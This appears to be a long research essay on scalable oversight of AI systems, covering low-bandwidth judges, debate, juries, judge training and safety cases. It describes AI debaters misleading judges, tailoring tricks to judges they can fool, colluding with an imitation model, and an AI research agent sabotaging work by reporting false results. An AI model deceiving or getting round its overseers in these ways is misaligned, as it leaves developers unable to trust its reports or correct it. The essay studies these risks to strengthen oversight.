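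## Can judges be shown so little that an attack does not fit?

Training finds a judge's mistakes by trying huge numbers of messages, so one defence is to allow only very short messages, which leaves few to try. A misleading argument usually takes at least a few sentences. If each judge reads only a few words, the argument may not fit, and developers may be able to test everything that does. Christiano proposed this in 2016 as a route to security amplification, his term for making a group harder to subvert than any of its members. It requires the members to work on an argument together without any of them reading all of it.

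### Answering a question that nobody reads

The proposal keeps amplification's cycle of splitting a question, combining the answers, training a model on the result and repeating with copies of that model. Each round is meant to make the group harder to attack. But in ordinary amplification, the person at the top still reads the whole question. Christiano's version, meta-execution, avoids this by giving people pointers, labels that stand for content without showing it. For example, someone might receive the message "What is the smallest number in the list [purple]?" They can open the first item, ask a new helper for the smallest number in the rest of the list, and compare the two. Nobody would see more than two of the numbers, even if the list contained thousands.

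The same method can work on language. Christiano imagines an agent that fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one helper sees each word and answers questions about it. Other helpers use those answers to work out the grammar and then the meaning, until a helper can work with "the claim that [x] has property [y]" without having seen the sentence. The attacker then has to get the helpers to write the phrase to each other, which the helpers can make harder by randomly varying their wording. If the phrase occasionally slips through, reliability amplification can outvote the helper who read it. None of this works if the phrase is so common that the helpers would use it anyway.

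A misleading argument is a more realistic threat to people than a magic phrase. To guard against one, the helpers would get questions such as "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and answer them by a general procedure instead of reading the argument and judging it by intuition. Christiano thinks people can find procedures that are somewhat more reliable than their intuitions. He also considers an argument that convinces people, still convinces them when they look at an outline of their own reasoning, and so on at every level. Splitting would never stop such an argument, but Christiano isn't sure that it would count as an attack, since people would endorse their reasons for believing it. This seems too generous, because people who share a false belief can endorse their reasoning at every level and still be wrong.

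### How many messages fit

A 20-bit input has about a million possible values (2^20). Ten people working full time could test them all in about five months at 30 seconds each. If each word carries ten bits, a 100-word message carries about 1,000 bits, so there are about 2^1,000 possible messages, a number with 302 digits, and nobody could test more than a negligible fraction of them.

William Saunders named this approach low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). Christiano had guessed that a judge would probably be safe with 10^8 possible inputs and probably wouldn't be with 10^30, but he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Saunders worked out how much a judge could see with each number of inputs.

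| Type of input | With 10^8 possible inputs | With 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row assumes that a word carries about 2.6 bits, because typical English is predictable. At ten bits a word, the limits would be about three and ten words. An attacker can write unusual English, so the row for arbitrary words is the safer guide.

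Christiano estimates that ten people could test about two million inputs a year, so testing even 10^8 would take them 50 years. But he expects people who look for attacks deliberately to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who pick inputs at random. Deliberate search could therefore match 50 years of random testing in between three weeks and five years.

Strictly, Christiano limits how unusual an input is, not how long it is. He imagines a person choosing questions at random with no bad intent. If µ(Q) is the probability that they choose question Q, its complexity is

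k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 choices has a complexity of 10 bits, however many words it contains. Splitting can lower the complexity because many different questions share the same parts. "When did [a] happen?" could be part of asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Half the time, the imagined person chooses a question by picking another question and taking one of its N parts. A part Q′ that appears in questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore satisfies

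µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

With 16 parts per question, a part shared by 100 equally likely questions is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as each of them, so its complexity is at least 1.6 bits lower. If only ten questions share it, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction. The hope is that every question complex enough to contain an attack can be split into parts too simple to contain one. Christiano says this definition of complexity can't be the right one and expects somebody to find a better one.

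Under low-bandwidth oversight, judges can still make systematic errors on short questions such as "Is 91 prime?", which fits easily into 20 bits. The advantage of low bandwidth is that developers can find such errors in advance. They could ask a judge about every number below 1,024 in roughly one working day and compare the answers with a computer's. A debater could then no longer win by steering towards 91. But for a question like "Is this a serious flaw in the study?", there may be no reliable answers to compare with. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, raised a similar objection to Christiano's plans for testing, arguing that the people running the tests won't recognise some catastrophic failures as failures.

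Another difficulty is that human judges remember earlier messages, so an attacker could spread an argument over many short ones. Fifty 20-bit messages carry as much information as one 100-word message. In meta-execution, the helpers are copies of a model, and developers can start a fresh copy that has seen none of the earlier messages. A person can't forget them on request, so the limit would have to cover everything a judge sees about the same case.

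### Tasks that may not survive splitting

Once developers have tested a judge on every possible input, they can replace the judge with a table of the answers. Saunders uses this to show how demanding the approach is. Anyone who doubts that a system could evaluate a research plan by looking up answers in a fixed table, however many times, should also doubt that low-bandwidth judges could do it.

Dai proposed translation as a hard case. A good translator has learned from thousands of examples and often can't explain why one phrasing is better than another. If no translator may see the whole sentence, this knowledge is lost. Christiano accepts that the quality would fall, and that after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and could suggest only consulting a dictionary. He writes that the scheme in effect replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer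 only the billion most common questions.

Christiano has two replies. The system could learn to use outside sources, including human translators, while limiting how far it trusts them. The pieces may also be more powerful than they seem. He played three rounds of a picture debate much like the cat-or-dog game described earlier and thought the honest debater could win quite easily. This suggests that a group could recognise a picture that none of its members had seen. But three rounds are very little evidence, and pictures are unusually easy to describe in pieces.

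The general question, called universality, is whether enough small pieces can add up to every thought the system needs. The group doesn't have to keep every human skill, because Christiano aims only to match what an AI trained by ordinary methods could do. But the group will get stuck if it can't work out ideas that its members lack. Dai gives the example of a group whose members don't know an important concept in linguistics. To translate well, they would have to discover it from small pieces, and a group that could do that could presumably do science in general.

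Nobody has shown whether people's answers to simple questions are enough for this. Christiano gives about even odds that amplification, if it works well, will rest on a small set of reasoning steps that people understand rather than a messy set learned from human behaviour. Hubinger has doubted that a low-bandwidth system could compete with less restricted ones. Developers under commercial pressure would probably not accept a large loss of ability to protect against attacks they have never seen.

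Restricting what judges see also removes a reason to trust them. When people have more to read, they bring common sense to a problem and may notice that something is odd even if they can't say why. Saunders observes that low-bandwidth oversight prevents them from using this kind of knowledge. Instead, people have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI learns from that.

### Mistakes in the splitting itself

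Somebody has to decide how to split each question. Dai compares this to programming, where people regularly make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. The group can then go wrong even though every member behaves well.

For instance, a group might have to answer "What does the user want me to do?" and split it into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Although both parts look harmless, the first answer will only approximate the user's values, and answering the second means searching for the action that scores highest on that approximation. This is the same problem as training against an imperfect reward model, and it arises without an attacker.

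These mistakes would also be hard to find. Dai considers an ambiguous sentence where one large branch of the tree estimates how likely one meaning is, and another branch does the same for the other meaning. If the translation is wrong, the error could come from any of thousands of small answers. A programmer would check whether the intermediate results made sense, but here nobody sees enough to tell. Saunders suggests working backwards from the right answer, asking at each point which smaller answer would have to change. This might take no more effort than producing the translation did, but it requires knowing the right answer, and several different changes could each fix the result.

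Christiano doesn't expect to correct the tree in this way. He would add the failure to a collection of past experience that the system consults in later decisions, and he wants the system to make fewer errors than a comparable AI trained by reinforcement learning. He also argues that developers can't avoid the problem by optimising less, because searching for the highest-rated action is a good way to get things done. A competitive system will therefore need ratings that stay reliable under that search.

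Christiano acknowledges a more basic limit, that security amplification can't by itself protect an overseer from the agent the overseer is training. In each cycle, the group supervises the training of a new model, and security amplification assumes that the group understands the model's behaviour well enough to notice when it is misleading them. The method also removes only weaknesses that came from people, so any that the training process introduces will remain. Christiano later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

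### People working on small pieces

Some of these questions can be tested with people today. In a game called relay programming, each programmer worked on a hard problem for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. The groups struggled to solve the problems. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts and needed the full ten minutes to read it. That participant made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organiser drew no firm conclusion, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the groups' difficulty.

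Ought (2020), a research nonprofit, had people evaluate arguments, rather than solve problems, in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with a few subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

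The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full argument split into an average of 4.2 steps, the combined verdict was right 69% of the time. It accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule in effect let the most sceptical judge of any step reject the whole argument. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe claims, including false ones.

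Under one rule, judges accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, they didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One expert argued that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The evidence showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but not that politics was the reason. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what the argument lacked.

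Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a 200-character quotation. Splitting the text had made a misleading argument more convincing, which is the opposite of what security amplification is meant to do.

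Ought's judges still saw far more than a low-bandwidth judge would. A 200-character quotation is about 35 words, or 350 bits at ten bits a word, and most judges saw several. Smaller pieces would be easier to judge, but there would be many more of them. If true arguments with 4.2 steps pass 42% of the time and the steps fail independently, each step passes about 81% of the time. Ought hoped to reach trees five levels deep, which would have about 150 steps if they kept branching at the same rate. Each step would then have to pass 99.4% of the time for 42% of true arguments to pass.

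Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections, making each step simpler and checking the experts' claims more carefully. These remedies are sensible, and the experts' own mistakes contributed to most of the rejections of true claims. But letting critics explain their objections also gives a dishonest critic more opportunity to mislead, which removes some of the protection that small inputs provide.

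### Letting AI systems narrow the dispute

In a newer approach, the AI systems narrow the dispute themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with a procedure modelled on human mediation. Two AI advisers start with different answers. In each round, they identify the premise or step on which their disagreement depends (the crux), and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

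The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two advisers had initially answered correctly. All the judges were AI models much weaker than the advisers.

| What the AI judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each adviser | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

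After a debate, the AI judges did about as well as if they had picked between the two answers at random. Resolving the disagreement worked better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the benefit ranged from 21.3 percentage points with one pair of advisers to 4.3 with the other. With the second pair, reading separate arguments worked better still. Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have given 64.6% accuracy, although a judge wouldn't normally know which adviser was stronger.

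In principle, a judge who has to check only the crux is well protected, because a single premise leaves little room for an attack. In this experiment, however, the judges received the whole exchange, and the advisers nearly always reached agreement themselves. When they did, GPT-4o-mini, one of the AI judges, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The advisers still disagreed at the end in only 12 cases, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how well a judge can decide an isolated crux.

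The procedure therefore moves most of the trust from the judge to the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", where both settle on a wrong answer. Stronger AI judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. The researchers did not train the advisers on the verdicts. If a judge accepts almost anything the advisers agree on, such training would reward them for agreeing even when they were wrong.

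## Do several judges, or better prepared ones, resist manipulation?

Developers can also try to make judges harder to manipulate without changing the arguments they read, either by using several judges or by preparing each one better. A jury protects against tricks that work on a minority of people, but does little about mistakes that most people share. Preparation may not help much, since large trials of training against phishing emails found small benefits or none.

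### How many votes is a panel worth?

A formula from statistics shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of extra votes. Suppose K judges vote, and the average correlation between their errors is r. The effective number of votes is

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

This is the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of the K correlated ones. Nine judges with r = 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/r, which is two here.

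Measurements on AI judges suggest that such high correlations are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

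All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The effective number of votes was only 2.7 even on questions where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, so ambiguous questions don't explain the shared errors.

Repeated votes from a single model help even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several verdicts per question from individual Qwen3 and MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The table applies the formula to the correlations from both papers.

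| Panel of AI judges | Correlation between errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine, reasoning step by step | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Five votes from one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Five votes from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different ones (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose members erred independently. The exception was an unstable method that closed more of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

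People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the human majority defined the right answer in these tests, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about the errors that matter most for oversight.

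The formula also describes average questions, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs fool the whole panel, the correlation was 0.09, so eleven judges count as 5.8 votes and 101 judges as 10.1. Both panels are wrong on the same 1% of inputs, despite the larger panel's higher count.

A jury helps when a crafted input fools fewer than half of the people who might serve on it. If a misleading argument fools 30% of people and jurors are drawn at random, it fools a majority of three jurors 22% of the time and a majority of eleven 8% of the time. An attacker then has to find arguments that fool most people, which are presumably rarer. The main case for choosing judges with different backgrounds is that a diverse jury may contain more people who see through any given trick. But the differences have to affect how they judge the question, which variety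 in age or nationality doesn't guarantee.

### Voting and discussion among people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted before and after reading it. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result for a human jury. In a simple version of this method, one juror with a confidence score of 90 outvotes two opposing jurors with scores of 40 and 45.

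| Way of combining three verdicts | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but they measure how the debate changed a jury's verdict, not how a jury compares with a single judge. Single judges in an overlapping group were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added about one percentage point. Weighting by confidence added another 2.8 points, or two of the 72 juries. With so few juries, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points. Confidence weighting looks promising, but this experiment can't establish that it beats a simple majority.

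The alternative of keeping only confident verdicts raised accuracy to 75.0% but discarded 72.4% of the verdicts, so 10,000 usable verdicts would require about 36,000 judgments. The discarded verdicts would probably cover many of the hardest questions, so the model would get the least feedback on the questions people are unsure about.

Both methods depend on confidence tracking accuracy, and in consultancy it didn't. Under confidence weighting, one juror made certain by a trick could outweigh two with sensible doubts.

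Discussion didn't help the human juries. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Earlier research that Carro and colleagues cite found that even one-minute discussions in small groups could improve collective accuracy, so the effect may depend on the task and on how people discuss it.

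Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, again with assigned true or false beliefs, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the judges had to reach a consensus. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and those with the right answer did so more often than those with the wrong one. In uniform panels of three that didn't have to agree, 25.8% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

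Mixed panels did better. When seven judges came from several models and had different assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to correct a mistake than to make one. Because Carro and colleagues varied the models and personalities together, they can't tell which helped. They also didn't test voting with mixed panels, so a simple vote might have done as well as discussion.

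### Does training people to spot deception work?

Many employers train staff to resist phishing, often by sending them harmless imitations of phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining what they missed. This resembles what psychologists call inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a trick so that they resist the real one later. Phishing is a useful comparison because employers can run trials with thousands of people who don't know which emails are tests.

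*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the employees received ten different imitation phishing emails, about one a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, with some emails fooling 1–2% of recipients and others 30%.

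The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish exercises may be more careful anyway. Among people shown static pages, those who completed more training failed more often. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no clear difference.

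*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, had an even worse result. It followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months, and people who received training after clicking later failed more often than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced failures slightly, but no more than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat, rather than through what it teaches.

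Other studies are more favourable to training. In laboratory experiments, people usually get better at spotting phishing after training, and an eight-month study of 19,000 employees also found a benefit, though training wasn't assigned at random. But the improvement may not last. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security tests had returned to their starting level after four or five months, and in one case after a month.

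Training would probably work somewhat better on judges than on office workers, because a developer can require judges to finish the course and test them afterwards. But a debater that is still being trained adapts to whatever the judges have learned. If they learn to distrust invented quotations, the debater's training will favour misleading arguments that contain none. The judges' course would therefore need regular updates to cover tricks from recent debates, and refreshers for judges who have forgotten the old ones.

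Warnings on suspicious emails and pooled reports from employees worked better in the study of 14,000 employees. Pooling meant that a few people who recognised an attack could protect the rest. It could suit oversight well because training makes a model repeat whatever wins. A new trick that appeared in thousands of debates would draw many reports even if only 5% of judges recognised it. Developers could then check the reports and look for the same trick in earlier verdicts. This wouldn't work for a trick that nobody recognises.

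### Measuring a judge in advance

A test of judges should distinguish those who judge better from those who are just more suspicious. The phishing trials mainly counted how often people clicked, so someone who ignored every email would have scored perfectly. In oversight, a judge who rejects everything punishes honest answers along with manipulative ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. A judge assesses a set of claims that the testers already know to be true or false. H is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and F is the share of false claims the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity is

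d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a judge accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 2. After a course on deception, the judge accepts only 2.3% of false claims, but also only 50% of true ones. d′ is still 2, so the course has made the judge harder to convince of anything but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Someone who looked only at the false claims would mistake this for a great success.

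A second measure, meta-d′, describes how well a judge's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Suppose two judges are both right on 70 of 100 claims, and each feels sure about 50 of the 100. The first is right on 45 of the claims they feel sure about and 25 of the rest, while the second is right on 35 of each 50. Only the first judge's confidence is useful for weighting votes or discarding doubtful verdicts. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how much of the information behind a judge's verdicts is also reflected in their confidence, and a ratio of 1 is ideal.

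A test with 50 true and 50 false claims takes more than eight hours at five minutes per claim, and a d′ of 2 would have a margin of error of about 0.6. Judges could provide the same information during ordinary work if they rated each claim in a debate separately instead of only naming a winner. However, developers could score only the claims whose truth they knew.

When a model has learned to make certain claims convincing, a judge may accept the false ones more often than the true ones, which gives a negative d′. Developers should report results for these claims separately, because good performance on easy claims will otherwise hide the failures.

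Many of these ideas are still research proposals. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, asks whether training signals improve when developers give less weight to a judge's less confident choices, or to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. It also asks whether pooling verdicts and letting judges talk before they rate an answer would help. Carro and colleagues' experiments give early answers for debates on unfamiliar science, but the researchers didn't train a model on the verdicts.

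In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues raise the related question of what human ratings measure. Decades of psychology research show that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, and that an arbitrary starting number can pull their estimates towards it. Researchers have rarely applied this work to people who rate long written answers. These effects could matter a great deal for juries, because showing every juror the same options in the same order may bias them all in the same direction. Varying the order between jurors would help cancel out one source of shared error.

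### Working conditions, rotation and separation

Even a capable judge may miss a rare fault after hours of reading work that is nearly all fine. AISI asks for ways to keep auditors attentive in these conditions. Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a fault, and an auditor catches 90% of faults but wrongly flags 2% of sound items. Only about one flag in 23 will be real, so the auditor has good reason to take their own suspicions less seriously. Planting 50 known faults among the 1,000 items would raise the fault rate to about one in 20 and let developers measure the auditor's d′ during the audit. But auditors may learn to recognise planted faults instead of real ones.

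Giving judges more time per question isn't always worthwhile, because they then reach fewer verdicts. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide very easy and very hard questions quickly and spend their time on those in between, where thinking is most likely to change the answer. Whether judges of AI output do this is an open question. If they do, an attacker could exploit the habit by making a false claim look either obvious or very hard to judge. Attention also varies between people. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants but kept only 507 responses, partly because some people failed an attention check or finished too fast.

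Keeping judges anonymous makes it harder for a model to use a trick only on the people it fools. Suppose a trick fools 5% of judges. If the model can identify them, it can use the trick only on them and behave honestly with everyone else, so every attempt succeeds and no other judge sees it. Without a way to tell judges apart, it has to try the trick on everyone and fails 95% of the time, which gives the other judges many chances to report the trick and allows training to discourage it. With three randomly chosen judges, the trick would fool a majority only 0.7% of the time.

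Regularly changing which judges see a model's work should also make it harder for the model to learn one person's habits or build a relationship with them. But a new judge may not recognise a trick that an experienced one has seen many times. Keeping judges anonymous may remove only a small part of the danger, since tailoring arguments to individuals made them little more persuasive in the experiments described earlier.

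The jury experiments provide no evidence on how well rotating judges or keeping them anonymous works. Each participant judged only one debate, so the experiments could not test rotation. The debaters never received information about the judges' beliefs, so the experiments could not compare these judges with ones the debaters knew more about. To measure the effect of each measure, developers would need to train models against both identifiable and anonymous judges, and against both fixed and changing panels.

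There is more evidence for keeping judges apart until they have voted. In the human juries, discussion raised confidence without improving accuracy, so voting separately did not make the verdicts less accurate. Separation also keeps a judge who has fallen for a trick from passing it on to the others, though a judge who has noticed the trick can't warn them. Developers could record each judge's verdict both before and after discussion. On questions with known answers, they could then see whether discussion had turned a correct majority into a wrong one.

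## Can an oversight scheme be proved safe when its judges make mistakes?

A scheme can be proved safe on the assumption that its judges' mistakes stay within stated limits, but nobody has yet shown that people's mistakes do. The proofs are still useful because they specify what developers would need to know about their judges.

### When the judge is right by definition

Most theorems about debate avoid the problem by treating the judges' answers as correct. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the human verdict settles the last round, and the proof does not allow for it to be wrong. Li and colleagues conclude from their limit on such protocols that extending debate to more problems will require theorists to stop treating human judgment as a black box.

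Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and now works at UK AISI, describes debate as a shortcut through a much longer process, in which someone would expand every argument and counterargument and put every final question to a judge. For debate to be safe, the full process must give safe answers, even if something disturbs it slightly, and training for debate must produce something close to that process. Systematic human error can make the first condition fail, whether or not the second holds.

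If M is the full oversight process and H is its human judges, the first question is whether M(H), the process run with those judges, is safe. Where people make systematic errors, M has to reach the answer through questions they get right. A judge who believes that 91 is prime will probably still agree that 7 × 13 = 91, so a scheme can avoid the mistake by asking about the multiplication instead of asking whether 91 is prime. But this only works if somebody knows that judges tend to get the direct question wrong, and often nobody will know that.

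### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving's proposal for mistakes in unknown places assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ. It then also lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, choose a set of questions making up at most ε of μ and replace the judges' answers to them with anything he likes.

Letting Bob replace the judges' answers on up to a fraction ε of the questions stops Alice from winning with a false claim. If the judges are wrong on at most that fraction, Bob can correct every wrong answer, so the debate runs on correct answers and Alice loses. If her claim is true, she wins only if her argument survives the worst replacements Bob could make.

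Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. Alice's claim is true if the answer to most of 301 particular questions is yes. If the judges say yes to 260 of them, Bob can reduce that to 160, which is still a majority, so Alice wins. If they say yes to 240, he can reduce it to 140, and she loses even if all 240 answers were right. She always loses if her argument depends on a single judgment.

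Other guarantees have similar restrictions, such as the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Chen and colleagues' scheme also needs results that survive some wrong answers, and they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people. This could remove mistakes that come from one wording or one person's lapse, but it doesn't help if most people get the question wrong however it is phrased.

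Even a small ε can let Bob replace every judgment relevant to a debate. A commenter on Irving's analysis gave the example of a debate about whether a particular program will ever stop running. The judgments relevant to that program may be a tiny fraction of all judgments about programs. If Bob can choose his set after hearing the question, he could replace them all, and Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without the judges.

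It is also unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggests giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, which would reveal mistakes that those teams don't also make. Another option is to raise ε until the scheme stops being useful and then lower it a little. Irving admits this isn't a great solution. It finds the highest error rate the scheme can tolerate, which may be lower than the rate at which people err.

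Developers also have to choose μ. They can record which questions trained debaters ask, but they may have no good description of the questions people normally face. Either way, they still have to assume something about how often people are wrong.

Finally, Bob's set of questions would be far too large to write down. Irving proposes copying Bob at the start and asking the copy, Cliff, whether to overrule the judges on each question. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps its choices consistent. Developers can check that Cliff doesn't overrule the judges too often by trying it on random questions from μ. If it overruled them on none of 300, developers could be 95% confident that it would do so on less than 1% of questions from μ. However, Cliff would have to work out in advance which human mistakes might matter, which could be very hard. The basic guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited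 computing power.

### Where the judges enter a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns something like a research paper. The main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

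The case needs four claims, and all of them depend on the judges to some extent.

| Claim | Role of the judges |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | Indirect: skilled play helps little if the judges reward the wrong answers |
| At that level of play, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases | Direct: the judges' systematic errors must be limited |
| The error rate stays low during use, because training continues | Indirect: the same kind of verdict supplies the reward |
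| The setting can tolerate that many errors | Partial: debates also screen the finished papers |

For the second claim, developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that the full process mostly gives true ones, which requires accurate judges. A model imitating people would give most of the verdicts, so developers have to limit both how often people are wrong and how often the model's verdicts differ from theirs.

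Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where developers know the answers. Good results there might not carry over to other subjects, where developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. The imitation model might also misrepresent human judgment deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

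An oversight scheme could fail even if its judges made no mistakes. A debater could use the same word in different senses in two subclaims. A judge who saw only one subclaim could answer correctly even though the argument as a whole was false. Some forms of debate let the opponent question a debater about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and it needs 30 bad actions to sabotage the research. It averages ten bad actions per run, and if the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million will reach 30. But a 1% average could also mean 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Systematic errors could well cluster like this, because if the judges get a question wrong, the same question may come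 up many times in one project. Buhl and colleagues would also require a finished paper to win several debates in a row, but this adds little protection if the judges make the same mistake in each.

Buhl and colleagues excluded value judgments and chose AI research partly because they expected people to have less systematic bias there. They still thought getting good human input would be one of the hardest parts, and concluded that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

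Three of the four later co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which casts doubt on the choice of subject. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a test on today's model reveals anything about a more capable one, and people may be systematically wrong about that even though it isn't a moral question. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

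Experts can share a mistake for a long time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not have time to correct a shared mistake before it does serious harm.

### Can people judge questions they have never considered?

Wei Dai worries that debate will lead judges to questions unlike any they have faced. They might give confused answers, or need a long time for philosophical reflection. Dai thinks people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to dissuade afterwards. Philosophers may make progress if left to themselves, but Dai doubts that this fragile process could withstand AI systems optimising against it.

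Irving broadly shared the concern and suggested two remedies. A scheme could report uncertainty when the debaters' questions differ too much from those people answer reliably. Researchers could also turn parts of a subject into formal definitions or code, so that fewer answers depend on human judgment. Dai was sceptical of the second because formal theories in philosophy have a poor record. Dai cited decision theory (the study of rational choice) and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence), where proposals that looked good at first turned out to have flaws.

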